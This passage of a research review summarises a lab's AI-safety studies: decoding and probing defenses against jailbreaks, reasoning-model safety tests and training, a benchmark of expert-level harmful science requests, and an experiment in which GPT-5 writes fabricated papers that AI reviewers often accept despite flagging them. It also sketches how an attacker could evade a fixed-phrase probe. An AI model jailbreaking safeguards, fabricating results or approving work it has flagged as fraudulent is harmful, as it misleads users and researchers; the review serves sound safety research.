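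Probing worked much better while the model was writing than after it had finished. With no defense, Qwen 2.5 gave safe responses to 27 percent of the prompts from AutoDAN-Turbo, a newer relative of AutoDAN. Probing only the finished answer raised this to 29 percent, while probing during the writing raised it to 96 percent. In one example from the paper, a harmful answer ends with a bland paragraph about protecting oneself from crime, after which the warning no longer fits. Probing a fifth of the steps made generation 48 percent slower. Probing a twentieth made it 12 percent slower and kept most of the protection.

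Zhao and colleagues also retested SafeDecoding on two newer models, using Llama Guard as the judge. The table gives the average share of safe responses across seven jailbreaks.

| Model | No defense | SafeDecoding | SafeProbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 31.0% | 32.7% | 95.1% |
| Mistral | 12.3% | 19.3% | 98.2% |

SafeDecoding did poorly in these tests. Even AutoDAN, which it had stopped completely on Vicuna, succeeded about four times in five on both models. This may be partly because the lab had not released experts for these models, so Zhao and colleagues trained their own and kept SafeDecoding's default settings. They were also proposing a competing defense. Even so, the figures suggest that the 2024 results don't transfer to newer models without further tuning.

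*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* (October 2026) returns to the first token, using the model's probabilities for it to block harmful requests before any writing begins. The paper criticizes earlier decoding defenses, including SafeDecoding, for refusing too many harmless requests and for relying on internal signals that differ between models. Wang and colleagues' retest supports the first criticism. The second is less fair to SafeDecoding, which uses only output probabilities. Xu and colleagues had also trained one expert on refusals from several models, and it protected Vicuna, Llama 2 and Guanaco about as well as each model's own expert did.

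Adaptive attackers remain a problem for the newer methods too. Zhao and colleagues made their jailbreak prompts with existing attacks, none of which targets the probe. SafeProbing relies on one fixed phrase, so an attacker who knew it could search for prompts that produce harmful answers the model is unlikely to follow with "illegal and unethical". Choosing the steps at random would not prevent this, because such an answer would pass the probe at any step.

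## Reasoning models, scientific knowledge and research agents, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the lab moved from stopping particular attacks to measuring how safely newer kinds of model behave and, in one project, training them to behave more safely. It started with reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before their final answer. BadChain had already planted a backdoor in such steps. The new concern was that a model might work out harmful details in its reasoning, where users can often read them, and then refuse the request in its answer.

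### Judging the reasoning as well as the answer

In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for an automatic judge that could handle such long responses. They gave six reasoning models the 60 requests in the short version of StrongReject, a collection of requests that a safe model should refuse, and labeled the responses by hand. Llama Guard agreed with the human labels 88 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for phrase matching, the method behind SafeDecoding's main results. Both figures may be somewhat high because the researchers first dropped the responses they could not confidently label, about a quarter of the total.

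They then used Llama Guard to test 12 models: DeepSeek-R1, six smaller models trained on long reasoning in the style of R1, and five models from other developers, including Google's Gemini Thinking and Qwen's QwQ. They left out OpenAI's reasoning models because OpenAI hides the reasoning. The tests used all 310 requests in the full StrongReject collection and 250 from WildJailbreak, a set of machine-written jailbreaks based on tactics real users have tried.

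On StrongReject, the share of safe responses ranged from 19 percent for the smallest R1 model to 97 percent for QwQ. On WildJailbreak, no model exceeded 67 percent, and QwQ fell to 64 percent. Larger models in the R1 family were generally safer.

The researchers also sampled five responses to each request in a smaller set, since a user can ask again. Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, responded safely 72.7 percent of the time on StrongReject, but all five of its responses were safe for only 41.7 percent of the requests. Five tries were therefore enough to get a harmful response to more than half of the requests. If every response had the same independent chance of being safe, all five would be safe for only about 20 percent of the requests (0.727⁵), so Kimi's failures were concentrated on certain requests.

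### Less reasoning, safer answers

Jiang and colleagues next changed how much the R1 models reasoned, without retraining them. To remove the reasoning, they began each response with an empty reasoning section. To shorten it, they filled that section with a sentence saying the request needed little thought. To lengthen it, they deleted the marker that ends the reasoning whenever the model produced it, up to ten times or until the reasoning reached 10,000 tokens. The table gives the share of safe responses for four of the six models tested. Each model's name includes its size in billions of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers.

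| Model and test | Normal | Lengthened | Shortened | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B, StrongReject | 19.2% | 31.0% | 71.2% | 95.2% |
| R1-7B, StrongReject | 36.4% | 42.2% | 94.2% | 99.7% |
| R1-8B, StrongReject | 46.6% | 61.3% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| R1-70B, StrongReject | 55.3% | 86.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| R1-1.5B, WildJailbreak | 48.8% | 61.2% | 68.4% | 92.8% |
| R1-7B, WildJailbreak | 49.6% | 52.0% | 64.0% | 89.2% |
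| R1-8B, WildJailbreak | 48.8% | 52.0% | 70.8% | 96.8% |
| R1-70B, WildJailbreak | 67.2% | 73.6% | 94.8% | 98.8% |

Removing the reasoning was the most effective change. The idea came from ChatBug, but here the operator writes the beginning of the response instead of an attacker.

Some of the improvement is automatic, because a response without reasoning gives the judge less text to rate as unsafe. But the answers themselves must have become safer too. When the researchers judged the final answers separately, 63.5 percent of the R1 family's answers to StrongReject were safe in normal use, compared with 95 percent or more without reasoning.

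It is less clear why longer reasoning also helped. Jiang and colleagues suggest it gives a model more chances to notice and correct a harmful line of thought. Neither extreme is a good way to run a reasoning model, since cutting the reasoning gives up its benefits and extending it makes every answer slow and expensive.

The separate judgments also suggest that visible reasoning could serve as a warning sign. On StrongReject, about 4 percent of answers were harmful when the reasoning was safe, compared with 61 percent when the reasoning was harmful. On WildJailbreak, the figures were 12 and 82 percent.

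### Training on safe reasoning

The researchers built the SafeChain dataset to make reasoning models safer while preserving their reasoning. They took 50,000 prompts from WildJailbreak and had R1-70B write five responses to each. They kept a prompt only if Llama Guard rated all five responses safe, then chose one at random. This left 40,000 examples, each including R1-70B's reasoning. For comparison, they made a second dataset from the same prompts, with safe answers by GPT-3.5 and no reasoning.

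They trained R1-7B and R1-8B on each dataset. The table shows the share of safe responses on the two safety tests and of correct answers on two math tests and one programming test.

| Model and training | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-7B, none | 36.4% | 49.6% | 83.4% | 40.0% | 39.3% |
| R1-7B, GPT-3.5 answers | 95.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% | 33.3% | 14.5% |
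| R1-7B, SafeChain | 53.4% | 61.2% | 83.6% | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| R1-8B, none | 46.6% | 48.8% | 86.6% | 16.7% | 40.4% |
| R1-8B, GPT-3.5 answers | 98.1% | 97.2% | 70.0% | 16.7% | 17.4% |
| R1-8B, SafeChain | 62.3% | 62.8% | 83.2% | 43.3% | 40.5% |

SafeChain mostly preserved reasoning ability, though R1-8B lost 3.4 points on MATH-500. The changes in scores on AIME, a school math contest, mean little because a year's contest has only 30 problems. The gain in safety was modest, and R1-7B still responded harmfully to almost half of the StrongReject requests. The GPT-3.5 answers made both models far safer but cut their LiveCodeBench scores by more than half. With either dataset, though, both models improved on two other programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP.

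Jiang and colleagues attribute the safety of the GPT-3.5 version to GPT-3.5's strict moderation. Another possible cause is that the models learned to stop reasoning from answers that contained none. That would explain the gain in safety, since removing the reasoning had already made the same models safer. It would also explain the drop on LiveCodeBench if its problems depend on reasoning more than those in the other two programming tests.

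The data filtering may also have limited SafeChain. The researchers dropped every prompt for which R1-70B gave even one harmful response, which removed the cases where a good example would be most useful for training. The two safety tests contain only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. The researchers acknowledge that they tested only single-turn conversations in English.

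### Stronger teachers

SafeChain is one of several projects in which the same students studied what one model can learn from another. Most of the others were meant to make models more capable. *Magpie* (2025) showed that a safety-trained model given an empty prompt can generate training data for other models. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that a small model may gain little from imitating the reasoning of a much stronger one.

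In *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), including Jiang, Li and Poovendran, proposed choosing training answers to suit the student model. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that models often lose the ability to solve problems they answered correctly earlier in training. Neither is a safety paper, but the second finding is a reason to check a model's abilities throughout safety training as well as at the end.

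### Dangerous questions that need expert knowledge

Many safety tests use requests that anyone could understand. GPT-4.1 gave almost no harmful answers to AdvBench, the collection of requests used in the ArtPrompt and ChatBug experiments. In *SoSBench*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked whether such models give harmful answers just as rarely when a request uses specialist scientific language. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

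SoSBench has 3,000 harmful requests, 500 each in biology, chemistry, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. The researchers began with substances and concepts that US agencies, United Nations bodies or other authorities classify as hazardous. They added technical names for these from scientific databases, then put the terms into request templates, some from AdvBench and some of their own.

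To make the requests more varied, they had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them repeatedly. Three small models answered each new version, and Llama Guard counted the harmful answers. When the program chose what to rewrite next, it gave a request with s harmful answers a weight of s + 1, so a request with two was three times as likely to be chosen as a request with none. Once all three models had answered the same request about a term harmfully, the program moved on to other terms, which spread the requests across many hazards.

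The researchers aimed to exclude requests that none of the small models would answer harmfully, so SoSBench favors requests known to get past some models' safety training. Its scores therefore don't estimate how often a model would answer harmful scientific questions in general.

The researchers used GPT-5 to judge the answers against a written policy because it matched human labels better than the other judges they tried. Where a model showed its reasoning, they judged that too. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for eight of the 26 model versions in the main test.

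| Model | Biol. | Chem. | Med. | Pharm. | Phys. | Psych. | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning on | 6 | 16 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, reasoning off | 15 | 13 | 26 | 29 | 11 | 13 | 18 |
| GPT-5 | 11 | 12 | 33 | 42 | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 29 | 24 | 43 | 65 | 24 | 24 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35 | 34 | 49 | 63 | 47 | 29 | 43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 31 | 57 | 85 | 41 | 50 | 50 |
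| Grok 3 | 89 | 64 | 86 | 95 | 80 | 89 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 83 | 81 | 96 | 87 | 81 | 85 |

Results varied widely by developer. Every version of Claude except one stayed below 25 percent, while both versions of Grok and all three DeepSeek models were above 70 percent. GPT-5 rated itself one of the safer models, but it rated several Claude versions safer still, which is some evidence against favoritism.

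Pharmacology was the worst field for 24 of the 26 versions. Jiang and colleagues think safety training is weaker in fields that earlier tests covered less, and they recommend involving experts from those fields. Models specialized in science were no safer than general ones. The six science models tested gave harmful answers to between 59 and 92 percent of requests, and a biomedical model had the highest rate.

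Here, unlike in the SafeChain experiments, turning on reasoning made all three Claude models safer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of harmful answers fell from 43 to 14 percent. Claude's developer may have trained it to consider safety when reasoning, while the smaller R1 models learned to reason mainly from examples meant to improve their problem solving. If so, how a model was trained to reason affects its safety more than whether it reasons.

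Allowing more reasoning raised the rate of harmful responses for two models that show their reasoning and slightly lowered it for two that hide it. Much of this difference could come from the method, because longer visible reasoning gives the judge more text to flag.

The scores also record only whether an answer violates the policy, not how dangerous it is, so a vague reply and a usable set of instructions can count the same. Jiang and colleagues propose grading severity in future work. They also note that they tested only text, without search tools, and drew mostly on US and international rules. The newest models in the study date from August 2025 and have since been replaced, so the table is not a guide to current models.

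### AI reviewers and fabricated research

AI systems now write research papers, and some conferences and researchers also use them to help review papers. In *BadScientist*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when AI both writes and reviews fraudulent papers. Their program used GPT-5 to write papers on AI topics with invented results, without running any experiments. Three OpenAI models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then reviewed the papers.

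To decide what counted as acceptance, the researchers had the same AI reviewers score 200 real submissions to a major 2025 machine learning conference. They set a strict threshold to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32 percent, and a looser one at the score above which human reviewers had accepted at least half of the papers. Across six versions of the program, the AI reviewers accepted between 32 and 67 percent of the fabricated papers at the strict threshold and between 49 and 82 percent at the looser one. The 82 percent in the paper's abstract is the highest of these twelve rates. Even the least successful version's papers were accepted at the strict threshold about as often as real submissions.

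The reviewers often flagged problems in a paper and recommended acceptance anyway. At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern in 31 to 52 percent of the papers, depending on the version. The reviewer that flagged the most papers, o3, still gave passing scores to 26 to 52 percent of those it flagged. In three versions, o4-mini gave passing scores to every paper it flagged, but it flagged only 2 to 6 percent of the papers in those versions, so this result rests on a handful of cases.

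Jiang and colleagues also prove that averaging several reviewers makes a verdict more reliable. Suppose M independent reviewers score a paper on a scale from a to b, each with variance σ², and the paper's expected score is γ points from the threshold. The chance of a wrong verdict is then at most:

exp(−Mγ² / (2σ² + ⅔(b − a)γ))

Adding reviewers shrinks this bound quickly, but the bound counts a verdict as wrong only if it differs from the one the same reviewers would reach on average. If all of them find a fabricated paper convincing, averaging makes them accept it more consistently. Three models from one company are also likely to miss some of the same problems.

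Asking the reviewers to look for fabrication did not solve the problem. On a mixed set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers, it raised the share of papers that drew a concern from 57 to 86 percent, but also raised the acceptance rate from 28 to 44 percent. The researchers call this paradoxical. The result is hard to interpret because half the papers were real, so some of the extra acceptances may have been correct.

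The best detector was o3, which classified 67 percent of the papers correctly. It caught 82 percent of the fabricated papers but also flagged 45 percent of the real ones. If 5 percent of a conference's submissions were fabricated, more than nine in ten of the papers it flagged would be real. The other models' scores were within the range expected from guessing, since chance can move a score on 100 papers by several points.

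Jiang and colleagues conclude that AI systems are not ready to review papers alone. They recommend that conferences accept a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrules the flag. They also recommend treating a flag as a reason to check, not an accusation, and allowing appeals. These rules are sensible, but with a detector this inaccurate they would create a lot of work for people.

No humans reviewed the fabricated papers, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would do better than the AI reviewers. Human reviewers also usually take reported results on trust. The AI reviewers could not search the literature or run code, and the researchers expect adding such tools to be an important next step. Requiring submissions to include data and working code might help both human and AI reviewers more than closer reading would.

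The group was more cautious about what it made public than it had been with ArtPrompt and ChatBug. It released the evaluation tools and sample papers but restricted the program that writes the papers to approved users. According to Jiang's home page, the study won a best paper award at Agents4Science in October 2025. Jiang and colleagues published it at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

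### Tests of what agents can do

The group has also helped measure the abilities of AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. Xu leads AutoLab, an open test of how well agents do research in machine learning and computer systems. Yuetai Li and Poovendran are among several hundred people who contributed data to *Agents' Last Exam*, a much larger project led by the University of California, Berkeley.

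Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built that test from projects that professionals had already completed in 55 fields, so a program can check an agent's output against a known result. In June 2026 the best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, fully completed less than half of the easiest tasks and under 10 percent of the hardest. The average on the hardest tasks was below 1 percent. The test measures agents' ability to do the work and does not cover whether they would refuse a harmful assignment.
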